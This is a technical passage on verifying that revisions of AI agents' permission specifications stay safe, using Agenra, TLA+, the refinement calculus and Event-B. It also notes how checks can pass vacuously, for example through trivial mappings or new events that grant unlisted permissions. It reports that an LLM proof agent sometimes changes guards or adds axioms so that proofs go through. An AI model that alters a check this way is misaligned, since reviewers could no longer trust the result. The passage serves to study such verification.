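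A check can fail to find a simulation even when the new version still allows every sequence the old one did. Suppose the old version allows A and then either B or C, while in the new version A leads to one of two states, one that allows only B and one that allows only C. Both versions allow the same sequences, "A, then B" and "A, then C". But neither of the new version's states after A allows both B and C, so the old version's steps have no simulation in the new one. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that this cannot happen if the new version is deterministic, meaning it has one starting state and each sequence leads to only one state.

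Agenra can reject a revision that loses nothing, even though its first-fit allocation is deterministic. The search for a relation may exceed its budget. Agenra also checks each effect separately, even when one call deletes several objects, so it may require a match from an intermediate state that no call leaves behind. A rejection is therefore inconclusive until someone finds a specific sequence and confirms that only the old version allows it.

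### Searching for forbidden sequences

The search for forbidden sequences tries every combination of calls and results in a finite model, up to a chosen number of events. It also looks for a sequence that fits the developers' description of useful behavior. If it finds neither kind of sequence, it reports the policy as "vacuous", so a version that forbids everything doesn't pass. One useful sequence is enough to avoid this verdict, so the test is much weaker than W ⊆ N.

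Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues apply both methods to an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once and with a reviewer's approval. The agent looks up her address in a directory. Raising the limit on lookups from one to two is certified to preserve every old sequence, and it lets the agent check the address again. Raising the limit on sends from one to two is also certified, but the search then finds a sequence in which the agent sends the report twice, each time with a fresh approval. Both changes loosen the rules, so both would fail a refinement check. A person would still have to decide that only the extra lookup is harmless.

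The search takes much longer as the limit on events rises. With six tools and at most six events, it visits 66,575 states in under a second. Raising the limit to eight events increases this to more than 12 million states and about two and a half minutes, and the result still doesn't cover sequences of nine events. Checking a certificate took about a tenth of a second in the paper's timing tests, and its result holds for sequences of any length.

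### What 51 revisions can show

The paper also tests the certificates on 51 revisions that its authors wrote. These consist of all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions, changes to quotas, objects, arguments and lookup rules, and additions or removals of permissions. A separately written program explored every sequence that each version allows, which was possible because the quotas are finite. It found that 21 revisions preserve all the old sequences and 30 lose at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. Sixteen of the certificates came from the three recognised kinds of edit, and the other five came from proposed relations.

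A smaller comparison, which includes the widened permission, shows why one check can't replace the other. It uses six sequences that legitimate work needs: deleting only A, deleting only B, and deleting both in either order, in one call or two. The forbidden sequences are those that delete either object twice or delete a third object, C.

| Revision | Needed sequences kept | Allows a forbidden sequence | Certified |
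|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the permission for B to A or B | 4 of 6 | yes | no |
| Add another permission for A | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | no | no |
| Reverse the order of the permissions | 6 of 6 | no | yes |

Removing the permission for A is a tightening and would pass a refinement check, yet only one of the six needed sequences survives.

The 30 refusals add little evidence about whether the method is sound, because the proofs, given their assumptions, already rule out a certificate for a revision that loses a sequence. They are more useful as a test of the surrounding software, which the proofs don't fully cover. The 21 certificates show that the method can recognise a range of harmless edits, but not how often it would succeed in practice, since the authors chose the edits and almost half are reorderings of a single list. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and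 colleagues say the corpus is neither evidence of completeness nor a representative sample.

One certified change comes from a real project. Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI, raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. In a model with two chats, all 63 message sequences allowed under the old quota are among the 2,047 allowed under the new one. But Dyad restores quota when a message fails and resets it after a set period, and the model includes neither rule. The result therefore applies only to successful messages sent one after another within a single quota period.

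### Assumptions behind the certificates

The certificates assume that outside services return identical results under both versions. If a directory gives the agent a different address after the revision, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the old task will still work. The proofs also don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean, so a mistake there could make the running system differ from the one Lean checked.

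The proofs also assume that each call finishes before the next begins. *Agenra*'s program enforces this with a lock, but many agents make calls in parallel. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats stale authorization as the central problem for such systems. An authorization is stale when it rests on a record that has since changed. If the office agent requests two transfers of 300 dollars at once, a program may check both against a running total of zero and approve both, so the agent spends 600 dollars despite a limit of 500.

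## How is refinement between versions checked and proved in TLA+?

TLA+ expresses step-by-step matching as formulas that programs can check. Developers write each version as a formula that is true of exactly the behaviours that version allows. The new version refines the old one when its formula implies the old one's, which Lamport (2019) summarises as "implementation is implication" in *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*.

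### The deletion rule as a formula

Two Boolean variables are enough to state version 1's deletion rule for a single file. The variable backedUp records whether a backup exists, and deleted records whether the agent has deleted the file.

```
Init₁   ≜  ¬backedUp ∧ ¬deleted
Backup₁ ≜  ¬backedUp ∧ ¬deleted ∧ backedUp′ = TRUE ∧ deleted′ = deleted
Delete₁ ≜  backedUp ∧ ¬deleted ∧ deleted′ = TRUE ∧ backedUp′ = backedUp
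Next₁   ≜  Backup₁ ∨ Delete₁
Spec₁   ≜  Init₁ ∧ □[Next₁]_vars₁
```

The sign ≜ means "equals by definition". A plain name stands for a variable's value before a step, and a primed name for its value after the step. Delete₁ is therefore true of a step when the file exists and has a backup before the step, and no longer exists after it. Init₁ describes the starting state, and Next₁, the next-step relation, describes the changes that version 1 allows.

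The box □ means "always", so the formula after it must hold at every step. The subscript vars₁ lists version 1's variables, backedUp and deleted. The square brackets also allow steps that change none of these variables, called stuttering steps, so [Next₁]_vars₁ is short for Next₁ ∨ (vars₁′ = vars₁). Spec₁ is therefore true of a behaviour that starts with an undeleted file and no backup, and in which every step is a backup, a deletion of a backed-up file or a stuttering step.

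Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, explains the need for stuttering steps with a digital clock whose minute display is covered by tape. A specification that requires the hour to change at every step seems to fit the covered clock. Removing the tape reveals 59 consecutive steps that change only the minutes, so the clock violates the specification even though its hour display works as before. If the specification allows stuttering steps, which leave the hour unchanged, the uncovered clock still satisfies it.

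Version 2 raises the same problem, since it adds a variable for approval:

```
Init₂    ≜  ¬backedUp ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬deleted
Backup₂  ≜  ¬backedUp ∧ ¬deleted ∧ backedUp′ = TRUE
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨approved, deleted⟩
Approve₂ ≜  ¬approved ∧ approved′ = TRUE
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨backedUp, deleted⟩
Delete₂  ≜  backedUp ∧ approved ∧ ¬deleted ∧ deleted′ = TRUE
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨backedUp, approved⟩
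Next₂    ≜  Backup₂ ∨ Approve₂ ∨ Delete₂
Spec₂    ≜  Init₂ ∧ □[Next₂]_vars₂
```

### Proving that version 2 refines version 1

The refinement mapping from version 2 to version 1 keeps backedUp and deleted and forgets approved. If version 1 is in a file called Version1, under the name Spec, the developers can state the claim in version 2's file as follows:

```
V1 == INSTANCE Version1 WITH backedUp <- backedUp, deleted <- deleted
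THEOREM Spec₂ => V1!Spec
```

The WITH clause maps each variable of version 1 to an expression in the variables of version 2. Here each expression is just the variable of the same name, but it could be a long formula. The theorem states that, under this mapping, every behaviour that version 2 allows is also a behaviour that version 1 allows.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) breaks a refinement theorem into two proof obligations, which correspond to the two conditions for a simulation. Each initial state of the new version must map to an initial state of the old version, and each step of the new version must map to a step of the old version or to a stuttering step.

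Init₂ makes all three variables false. After the mapping forgets approved, the other two are still false, as Init₁ requires, so the initial states match. The steps fall into three cases:

- A Backup₂ step meets every condition of Backup₁.
- An Approve₂ step changes only approved. In version 1's terms nothing happens, so it becomes a stuttering step.
- A Delete₂ step meets every condition of Delete₁, and approved as well.

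Version 2 therefore refines version 1. If the old version also has a liveness clause, Lamport and Merz add a third obligation, that every behaviour of the new version satisfies this clause after translation. The case analysis above cannot prove this because the obligation concerns whole behaviours.

### A revision that fails

Suppose the developers misread the request for approval as replacing the backup requirement, so that Delete₂ no longer requires backedUp. The initial states, backups and approvals still match. But a deletion matches Delete₁ only if a backup exists, and the altered Delete₂ doesn't ensure this. The match fails when approved is true and the other two variables are false.

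An unmatched step is not yet a counterexample, because the agent might never be able to reach the state where it begins. Here it can, with a single approval:

| Step | backedUp | approved | deleted | Under version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | initial state |
| Approve | false | true | false | stuttering step |
| Delete | false | true | true | forbidden, because no backup exists |

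The counterexample is "approve, delete". The altered version also forbids deleting a backed-up file without approval, which version 1 allows, so neither version refines the other.

The developers might repair this by letting people approve a deletion only once a backup exists. The condition backedUp then moves from the deletion rule to the approval rule. A deletion still has no match in the state with approval and no backup, but the agent can no longer reach that state. The proof must establish this with an invariant, a formula that is true in every reachable state. Here the invariant is approved ⇒ backedUp, where ⇒ means "implies". It holds at the start, when approved is false. Every step preserves it, because an approval requires a backup and no step removes a backup. A backup therefore exists before every deletion, and the second obligation holds for all reachable states.

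This repaired version refines version 1 even though its deletion rule never refers to backups. A reviewer who read only that rule would probably reject the version.

### When the new version lacks the information for a mapping

Sometimes the new version refines the old one, but its states don't contain enough information to work out the old version's states. Suppose the old version of the daily transfer limit keeps a list of the day's payments and allows another payment if the sum stays within 500 dollars. The new version keeps only the total but allows the same payments. A total of 300 dollars could come from one payment or from several, so no function of the total returns the list. Lamport gives a similar example of two programs that report the average of their inputs, where one keeps every input and the other keeps only their number and sum.

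Developers can supply the missing list by adding an auxiliary variable, which doesn't change the visible behaviours a specification allows. A history variable h starts as an empty list, and every payment appends its amount. No rule depends on h, so it cannot affect whether a payment is allowed. The mapping then substitutes h for the old version's list. Given the invariant that the total equals the sum of h, the new condition for a payment implies the old one, and the proof succeeds.

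A prophecy variable is needed when the old version makes a hidden choice earlier than the new one. Suppose the old version secretly picks one of two people each morning to review the next deletion, and the new version picks someone only when the agent asks. The mapping must supply the name in the morning, before the new version has chosen it. The developers add a variable that holds a guess, and restrict the later choice to the person guessed. The guess can be either person, so every visible behaviour remains possible.

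A proof uses stuttering variables when the old version takes more steps than the new one. If the old version moves a file to a bin before erasing it and the new version erases it at once, the proof adds a step to the new version that changes nothing visible. To prove that an hour clock implements an hour-and-minute clock with its minutes hidden, Lamport and Merz add 59 such steps between changes of the hour.

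Abadi and Lamport proved that auxiliary variables are always enough under certain conditions. If the new version refines the old one, developers can add auxiliary variables to the new version so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that:

- The new version is machine closed, which means that its liveness clauses rule out no finite beginning that its step rule allows. Lamport's specification that required a number to be odd infinitely often, and so forbade multiplying it by 2, fails this condition.
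- The old version has finite invisible nondeterminism. Any finite visible beginning is compatible with only finitely many histories of the hidden variables, apart from stuttering.
- The old version is internally continuous. If it forbids a behaviour whose visible part is acceptable, some finite beginning of that behaviour, hidden variables included, is already unacceptable.

Lamport and Merz retell an example that breaks the second condition. In the old version, a hidden variable starts at any whole number, and a visible counter rises that many times. In the new version, the counter rises until it eventually stops. Both versions allow the same visible behaviours, but the old one breaks the condition because its hidden variable has infinitely many possible starting values. The third condition fails if, for instance, a hidden variable's initial value depends on whether the behaviour will ever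 end. A specification that contains only prohibitions is machine closed and internally continuous, so for many safety specifications only finite invisible nondeterminism would need attention.

Later work removed these conditions by using a constant that can predict the entire future of a behaviour. Lamport and Merz point out that this merely disguises reasoning about whole behaviours as reasoning about states, and gives a model checker states too complex to handle. Neither theorem provides a practical way to find a mapping.

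### A mapping that proves refinement trivially

The opposite danger is a mapping that is too easy to find. A thread on the TLA+ mailing list, Ristov and Singh (2023), *Proving the absence of refinement and valuables refinements*, describes a mapping that sends every state of the new version to the same initial state of the old one, which works for almost any pair of specifications.

This mapping sends every state of the faulty revision, which lets approval replace backup, to the state where backedUp and deleted are both false. The initial states match, and every step, including the deletion without a backup, becomes a stuttering step, so both proof obligations hold. The theorem is true, but it gives no assurance about deletions, because the agent never deletes anything in the translated behaviour.

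Singh notes that the trick works only without fairness conditions, which are liveness clauses that prevent a system from stopping while it could still act. If version 1 included one, a translated behaviour that stayed in its initial state forever would violate it, because a backup would remain possible but never happen. Adding a fairness condition to rule out the trick is usually wrong for a safety specification, though. A fairness condition on version 1's steps would oblige the agent to eventually back up the file and then delete it, when the rule is only meant to limit when the agent may delete files.

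Fairness does not exclude every misleading mapping either. In Ristov's example, one counter runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and another runs 0, 1, 2, 0. The longer counter refines the shorter if the mapping turns 2 into 1. The shorter refines the longer if a stuttering variable makes it pause at 1 and the mapping turns the pause into 2. According to Lamport, suitable auxiliary variables let us define a mapping between any two specifications under which one implements the other. He calls it meaningless to say that one specification implements another without stating which expressions replace the observable variables.

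Developers who compare successive versions should therefore settle on the mapping before they check a revision, and have someone review it. By default, each variable that stands for something observable, such as `deleted`, should map to itself, and developers should justify mapping it to any other expression. When they publish a passing result, they should include the mapping, because an outsider who sees only the theorem cannot tell a useful proof from an empty one.

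### What TLC, Apalache and TLAPS establish

Merz (2022), in *Tool Support for TLA+*, presents three programs that developers can use to check refinement. To see how their results differ, consider version 2 with several files, each with its own values of the three variables. Version 2 lets the agent delete file f only if approved[f] is true. A revision contains a slip and requires only that some file has approval:

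∃ g ∈ Files : approved[g].

The two conditions are identical when there is only one file, but with two files, A and B, the agent can back up B, obtain approval for A and delete B.

TLC is an explicit-state model checker: it visits the reachable states one by one. Developers must choose a finite instance, such as a set of one file, then give TLC the old version, under the mapping, as a property to check. TLC passes the faulty revision when the set has one file, but reports the three-step counterexample when it has two. A pass covers behaviours of any length, but only for the chosen instance, and with a very small chance of error because TLC may treat two different states as the same.

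Checking time grows quickly with the number of files. A file in version 2 has five reachable combinations of values, so n files have 5ⁿ reachable states, which is 3,125 for five files and almost ten million for ten. According to the official *TLA+ Tools* page, TLC's safety checks speed up roughly in proportion to the number of processor cores on machines with 32 or more. At that rate, 32 cores could handle about two more files than one core in the same time.

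TLC also stops at the first violation it finds. *AgentRFC* (2026), which uses TLC to look for security flaws in the protocols AI agents use to communicate, therefore runs it separately for each of 11 requirements. It then replays the counterexamples on a live implementation. *AgentRFC* checks invariants, not refinement, but developers revising a specification could likewise check the old version's deletion and transfer rules in separate runs, so that a violation of one would not hide a violation of the other.

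Apalache translates TLA+ into formulas for an SMT solver. In its bounded mode, it makes a copy of the variables for each state up to a chosen number of steps, k. The solver then searches for values that form the valid start of an execution and violate the property. With two files and k = 2, it would miss the slip, which takes three steps to appear. Apalache's *Running the Tool* warns that bounded checking may miss errors that need a longer execution.

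Apalache can remove the limit on execution length by checking an inductive invariant, which is a formula that holds initially and that every step preserves. This takes two queries, one about initial states and one about a single step. The obligations for a refinement mapping have the same form. The number of files must still be fixed. Konnov and Tran state in *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* that Apalache, like TLC, assumes fixed parameters and finite states.

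TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, can prove refinement for any number of files. A person, or increasingly an AI agent, writes a proof, and TLAPS splits it into small obligations for SMT solvers and other provers. A proof that version 2 refines version 1 would consider an arbitrary file f and go through the same three kinds of step as before, without using the number of files. The proof would fail for the faulty revision, because "some file has approval" doesn't imply that f has approval.

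| Check | Length of behaviours covered | Sizes covered |
|---|---|---|
| TLC | any | the chosen instance |
| Apalache, bounded | up to k steps | the chosen instance |
| Apalache, inductive invariant | any | the chosen instance |
| TLAPS | any | all that the theorem includes |

The wider coverage requires finding invariants, which takes work. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of etcd, a widely used data store whose servers elect a leader. Two different servers must never lead in the same term of office. Proving this requires a stronger invariant, under which every leader has votes from a quorum (a group large enough that any two such groups overlap) and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Two leaders in the same term would then share a voter, which the invariant rules out.

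A stuck proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is false or the invariant is too weak. The AI agents that Cheng and colleagues tested therefore used model checkers while writing their proofs, to test possible invariants and find counterexamples. People comparing versions could sensibly start with a small TLC run too, which would catch slips such as the one above within seconds, and then try to prove only the revisions that pass.

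### Two designs for obtaining consent

*Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent* (Pardo and Le Métayer, 2024) applies the method to rules about personal data. It starts from the European Union's data protection law, which in many cases lets companies use personal data only with a person's informed consent. In its abstract specification, people and companies each have a policy stating who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long. A company may collect an item of data only if its policy is at least as restrictive as the person's.

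Pardo and Le Métayer first used TLC to check two requirements of the abstract specification. Companies must always handle data under a policy that respects the person's choice, and people must receive a company's policy before it collects anything from them. They then checked two detailed designs against the specification:

- In the direct design, for websites with cookie banners, a company sends its policy to the person's browser. The browser compares it with the person's own policy and releases the data only if the company's is at least as restrictive.
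- In the indirect design, for shopping malls that track phones by Bluetooth, the company can't contact the phone before the phone broadcasts its address. The company therefore uploads its policy to a public repository. The phone downloads the policies and broadcasts its address together with those it accepts, and the company's device discards any address that comes without a matching policy.

TLC confirmed that both designs refine the abstract specification, so both inherit the two requirements and any others later proved about that specification. The abstract specification corresponds to the old version in a comparison of versions.

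The result applies to a small instance with one person, one data item, two companies and three policies, the smallest in which every kind of event occurs. Each check took less than ten seconds, but larger instances had too many states to check. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture that more people, items or policies would not change the result, partly because consent for one item doesn't affect another, but they leave a formal proof to future work. The conjecture is plausible, since each item has its own copy of the program that guards it. However, the assumption that items are independent cannot be tested with a one-item model, just as a one-file model cannot reveal that approval for file A permits the deletion of file B.

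### Specifications that change with a system

Most published uses of TLA+ refinement connect a design to a more abstract one, as in the consent case. Checks of a new version of a specification against its predecessor appear to be rare, even in the recent literature. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes closely related work on ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and that its developers continue to change.

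Ouyang and colleagues wrote one TLA+ specification of ZooKeeper's published protocol and another of the system as its developers built it. They report that the system specification does not strictly refine the protocol specification. In the protocol, a new leader sends its complete transaction history with the message announcing its leadership. In the real system, that message is only a signal, and the servers use one of three other methods to exchange the missing history. The difference is a deliberate optimisation, so the fact that strict refinement fails is not by itself evidence of a bug.

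Checking time was a larger obstacle. TLC could not finish checking the system specification within ten days for three servers, three transactions, and up to three crashes and three network failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided the specification into modules and wrote each at several levels of detail. To check a change to the code, they combine a detailed specification of the changed modules with simplified specifications of the rest. A simplified module must keep every action whose effects are visible to other modules. They found six severe bugs this way and verified the fixes, which ZooKeeper's developers have adopted.

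These checks looked for violations of invariants and did not compare the new behaviour with the old. The division into modules would also suit refinement checks, because a revision of a safety specification usually leaves most clauses unchanged. For a change to the deletion rule, the developers could model backups, approvals and deletions in full detail and keep only the parts of the transfer rules that the deletion rule depends on. In the office example it depends on none of them, so the transfer rules could be left out.

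## What do the refinement calculus and Event-B require of a revision?

Version 1 of the specification lets the agent delete a file only if a backup exists. In the refinement calculus, this condition is usually a precondition, and in Event-B it is a guard. The two look alike, but refinement may only weaken a precondition and may only strengthen a guard. A check that confuses them will pass some revisions that loosen the specification and reject revisions that tighten it.

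### Weakest preconditions

The refinement calculus is a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in small steps, each of which keeps everything the previous step guaranteed. R.-J. Back first added specifications to a small programming language designed by Edsger Dijkstra, and Carroll Morgan and others at Oxford developed a closely related calculus. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) explains that specifications and programs belong to a single language, so the refinement relation can also compare two specifications.

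The relation rests on the weakest precondition. For a program S and a condition Q on the final state, called a postcondition, wp(S, Q) is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with Q true. If S subtracts 1 from a whole number x and Q is x ≥ 0, then wp(S, Q) is x − 1 ≥ 0, or x ≥ 1. A program T refines S when

wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q.

In other words, T achieves Q from every state in which people could rely on S to achieve it.

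Morgan writes a specification as w : [pre, post]. It means that from any state where pre is true, the program must reach a state where post is true, changing only the variables in w. If post does not mention the variables' starting values, the weakest precondition is

wp(w : [pre, post], Q) = pre ∧ (∀w : post ⇒ Q).

The part in brackets requires every outcome that satisfies post to satisfy Q as well, because the program may produce any of them. Two rules follow from this formula:

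- Refinement may weaken the precondition. If pre implies pre′, replacing pre with pre′ gives a formula that is true in at least the same states, whatever Q is. So w : [pre′, post] refines w : [pre, post].
- Refinement may strengthen the postcondition. If post′ implies post, the outcomes that satisfy post′ are among those that satisfy post. If all the latter satisfy Q, so do all the former, and w : [pre, post′] refines w : [pre, post].

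In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock describe an operation that adds an element to a set and reports "Okay". Its precondition is that the element is not already in the set. A refinement removes the precondition and, if the element is already there, leaves the set unchanged and reports "AlreadyMember". Anyone who used the old operation only when its precondition held will notice no difference.

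### Silence as permission

In that example, the old specification left the result completely arbitrary when the element was already in the set. This makes sense for a component that other programmers use, because they are responsible for meeting the precondition and its author may assume that they do. In a safety specification it is dangerous. Suppose we write version 1's deletion rule as

deleted : [backedUp ∧ ¬deleted, deleted].

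When no backup exists, the precondition is false, so the weakest precondition is false for every Q. A false formula implies anything, so a new version may then allow any behavior and still refine the old one. It may allow the file to be deleted without a backup. It may even allow the office's money to be transferred to a stranger, because the restriction to changing only `deleted` also does not apply when the precondition is false.

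The extreme case is the specification [false, true], known as abort, which guarantees nothing in any state and which every program refines. A safety specification that has nothing to say about some situation would be an abort there. It must therefore treat silence as prohibition, as Cedar does when it denies every request that no rule covers. One way to do this in the calculus is to make the precondition true and move the permission into the postcondition:

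deleted : [true, deleted = deleted₀ ∨ (backedUp ∧ deleted)].

Here deleted₀ is the value before the step. Either the file stays as it was, or a backup exists and the file ends up deleted. The precondition is now true, which is the weakest possible, so a revision of this rule can no longer pass by weakening it. The check is therefore only whether the new postcondition implies the old one, which is the solver's query New ∧ ¬Old applied to a single step. Adding "∧ approved" to the second alternative strengthens the postcondition and passes, but removing backedUp weakens it and fails.

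### Guards

The other solution is a guard. A guarded command B → P can run P only when B is true, and Morgan and colleagues define its weakest precondition as

wp(B → P, Q) = B ⇒ wp(P, Q).

The guard is on the left of "implies", whereas the precondition was joined to the rest of its formula by "and". If a new guard B′ implies B, then B ⇒ wp(P, Q) implies B′ ⇒ wp(P, Q), so refinement may strengthen a guard but not weaken it. The table shows three revisions of version 1's deletion rule under both readings.

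| Revision | Conditions as a precondition | Conditions as a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval as well as a backup | fails | passes |
| No longer require a backup | passes | fails |
| Require approval instead of a backup | fails | fails |

The refinement check gives the correct result for all three revisions only if the condition is treated as a guard. If it is treated as a precondition, the check rejects version 2, which is stricter, and accepts a revision that lets the agent delete files that have no backup.

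When a guard is false, the weakest precondition is true for every Q, even an impossible one. Morgan calls such a command miraculous and notes that nobody can execute it to check. A command whose guard is always false refines every other command. Cavalcanti and colleagues advise anyone who reaches such a command while deriving a program to go back to an earlier step, because no executable program can implement it. In a list of permissions, an always-false guard only means that the agent may never take the action, as in the office version that allows only inactivity.

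### The proof obligations of Event-B

Guards are central to Event-B, a modelling language designed by Jean-Raymond Abrial. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have used it for safety-critical rail, aerospace and medical systems. An Event-B model, called a machine, consists of variables, invariants and events, and each event has a guard and some actions. When developers declare that one machine refines another, a program such as Rodin, the standard Event-B tool, generates formulas called proof obligations. The refinement holds if all of them are true.

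In version 1, the event for deletion is

```
delete   when  backedUp ∧ ¬deleted
         then  deleted := TRUE
```

and an invariant states that deleted ⇒ backedUp. Suppose that version 2 counts the backup copies of the file instead of recording only whether one exists:

```
delete   refines delete
         when  copies > 0 ∧ approved ∧ ¬deleted
         then  deleted := TRUE
```

The guards now use different variables, which the developers must relate through a gluing invariant, a formula that contains variables of both versions. Here it is backedUp ⇔ copies > 0. It serves the same purpose as the refinement mapping in a TLA+ proof.

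*pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) lists the obligations that its tool, a Python version of Event-B refinement, generates and passes to an SMT solver. Four kinds of obligation matter for the deletion rule.

Invariant preservation requires each event to keep the invariants true. Before a deletion in version 1, the guard ensures that backedUp is true. The deletion doesn't change backedUp, so deleted ⇒ backedUp is still true afterwards.

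Guard strengthening requires that the old event could have occurred whenever the new one can. For version 2 the obligation is

(backedUp ⇔ copies > 0) ∧ copies > 0 ∧ approved ∧ ¬deleted ⇒ backedUp ∧ ¬deleted.

The gluing invariant and copies > 0 together imply backedUp, and ¬deleted appears on both sides. The proof never uses the condition approved, which version 2 added.

Simulation requires that the old event could have had the new event's effect. Both events set `deleted` to true, so this holds. It would fail if the new event only hid the file and left `deleted` false.

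The gluing invariant must also still hold after each pair of matching events. It does here, because neither deletion changes backedUp or copies. If a revised deletion also erased the backup copies to save space, its guard would still be strong enough and its effect on `deleted` would still match, but copies would be 0 while backedUp remained true in version 1. Of the four obligations, only this one would fail.

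The starting states must also correspond, and they do, because backedUp is false and copies is 0. An event with no counterpart in the old version, such as a person's approval, must refine an implicit event called skip, which changes nothing. Approval changes only `approved`, which version 1 lacks, so it refines skip, just as it would count as a stuttering step in TLA+. The rest of Cataño's list concerns actions with several possible outcomes, proofs that a model eventually stops, and parameters that disappear in the new version, none of which occur in the deletion rule.

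### What a failed obligation tells a reviewer

If a revision of version 2 drops the backup condition, the guard becomes approved ∧ ¬deleted. Simulation and the gluing invariant still hold, but guard strengthening fails because the new guard no longer implies backedUp. A solver can give a counterexample in which the file is approved and not yet deleted, but no copies exist.

A reviewer learns from this which event is at fault and which of the old version's conditions is missing from the revision. In TLA+, the counterexample for the same kind of mistake was the sequence "approve, delete". That sequence shows how the agent goes wrong, but in a specification with dozens of conditions the reviewer would still have to work out which one is missing.

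The sequence can actually happen, whereas an obligation can fail because of a state that the system never reaches. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that looks for the smallest value in a list. One of its obligations failed because the model admitted a step from position 0 to position 1, although the algorithm starts at position 1 and only moves forward. An obligation fails for the same reason in the repaired office version, where approval requires a backup, until the developers add and prove the invariant approved ⇒ copies > 0. An obligation may also remain open because the automatic provers are too weak. So a reviewer should treat an open obligation as a reason to examine one particular condition, and run a model checker to find out whether the agent can exploit it.

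### A car that must pull over

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies these obligations to a self-driving car that has to change lanes and stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. The car has two controllers. The advanced controller may use machine learning, and nobody can verify its inner workings. The baseline controller follows a simple driving rule designed to be safe. A decision module monitors the car and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. The central question is whether the module always switches in time.

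For the final part of the manoeuvre, Kobayashi and colleagues wrote three machines:

- The first has a single driving event that updates the car's position x and speed v. Its guard requires that the car can still stop before its target with comfortable braking, or x_target − x ≥ v²/(2b), where b is the rate of braking.
- The second divides this event into four, according to which controller is in charge before and after each control cycle.
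- The third spells out how the baseline controller drives, which is to cruise for a calculated time and then brake.

The obligations helped Kobayashi and colleagues design the car as well as check it. They derived the rule for handing over control by trying to prove the obligations. The advanced controller may drive only while the car could still stop in time after two more cycles at full acceleration.

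One of their refined events satisfies guard strengthening even though a text comparison would suggest a drastic loosening. Its guard drops six lines from the previous version and adds two, but the dropped lines only set limits on the car's next position and speed. One of the new lines makes the car continue at constant speed, which fixes both values exactly, and these values lie within the old limits.

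Kobayashi and colleagues modelled only two of the manoeuvre's four parts in detail, and they assumed that other cars drive at constant speed and that the sensors make no errors. They also assumed that the advanced controller can take any action the first machine's guard allows. They prove that the handover rule preserves the stopping distance, but the same guard also contains the speed limit, and they assume, without proving it, that the advanced controller obeys that limit. A guard in a model constrains an AI system only if some part of the real system enforces it.

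People had to guide the proof of every obligation because the models needed real numbers. Rodin supports these only through an extension, and its automatic provers are weak with extensions. Someone who revised the braking formula would probably have to redo some of those proofs by hand.

### Language models as proof writers

Event-B Agent, the system that Wang and colleagues built, tries to automate this work. A language model divides requirements written in ordinary English into refinement steps and proposes gluing invariants, then writes a machine for each step. In the search for the smallest value, for example, the gluing invariant is that, while the search is running, the current candidate is the smallest value examined so far. Because the language model's proposals may be wrong, a model checker first looks for counterexamples and the provers then attempt a proof. If a proof obligation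 remains unproved, the language model chooses a repair from a fixed list of operations, guided by rules for common kinds of failure.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 models, from textbook algorithms to real systems, with an average of 182 obligations each. Using GPT-5, it took about 74 minutes per model and proved 97.86% of the obligations in the final machines. It did less well on the obligations that connect one machine to the next, as the following table shows.

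| Models | Refinement obligations proved | Without the repair rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 77.78% |
| Medium | 95.56% | 78.78% |
| Complex | 82.13% | 46.53% |
| All | 92.56% | 67.69% |

These figures are more impressive for drafting a model than for checking a revision, because a single open obligation leaves the refinement unproved. Wang and colleagues also report that the final models met 93.79% of the requirements. They calculated this from labels the language model attached to its own formulas, so a formula that misstates a requirement might still count as meeting it.

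The repairs are a more serious problem, because about 57% of the successful ones changed the model itself, for instance by strengthening a guard or adding an axiom. That is reasonable when the aim is to write a good model, but strengthening a submitted revision's guard until the proof succeeds only shows that a different revision would have been acceptable. Adding an axiom is worse, because the provers accept it without proof, and if it contradicts the others they can prove anything. An agent that checks revisions should therefore be allowed to propose invariants, which the provers must then prove, but not to change the guards, actions or axioms of either version. It could still suggest a stronger guard to the revision's author.

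### From adding detail to changing the rules

Both methods were invented to turn a simple description into a more detailed one. Morgan's calculus ends in executable code, and in Cataño's description of Event-B, each new machine adds details to the one before. Comparing two versions at the same level of detail takes less work. Most variables keep their meaning, so most of the gluing invariant just equates old and new values. Events that the revision doesn't change have trivial obligations. For each changed event, guard strengthening can be checked with a solver query about the old and new guards.

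Gluing invariants also help when a revision stores information differently. When the daily transfer limit's list of payments was replaced with a running total, the TLA+ proof needed a history variable to recover the list. A gluing invariant can instead state that the total equals the sum of the list. This works even though many lists have the same total, because a gluing invariant can be any relation, not just a function.

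Refinement steps that add detail normally keep all the old requirements, but a revision may remove one on purpose. The guard-strengthening check will then fail, as it should, and developers who want to control such a change need a different relation, such as retrenchment.

New events are a subtler problem because, in a safety specification, a new event may be an entirely new kind of action. When developers add detail to a design, a new event usually represents internal work that the old version was too coarse to describe, so it makes sense to accept it if it changes none of the old variables. Suppose a revision of the office specification lets the agent email files to people outside the company and records this in a new variable, `sent`. The event doesn't affect backups, deletions or transfers, so it refines skip, every obligation holds, and the revision passes, even though version 1 gave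 the agent no permission to email anything.

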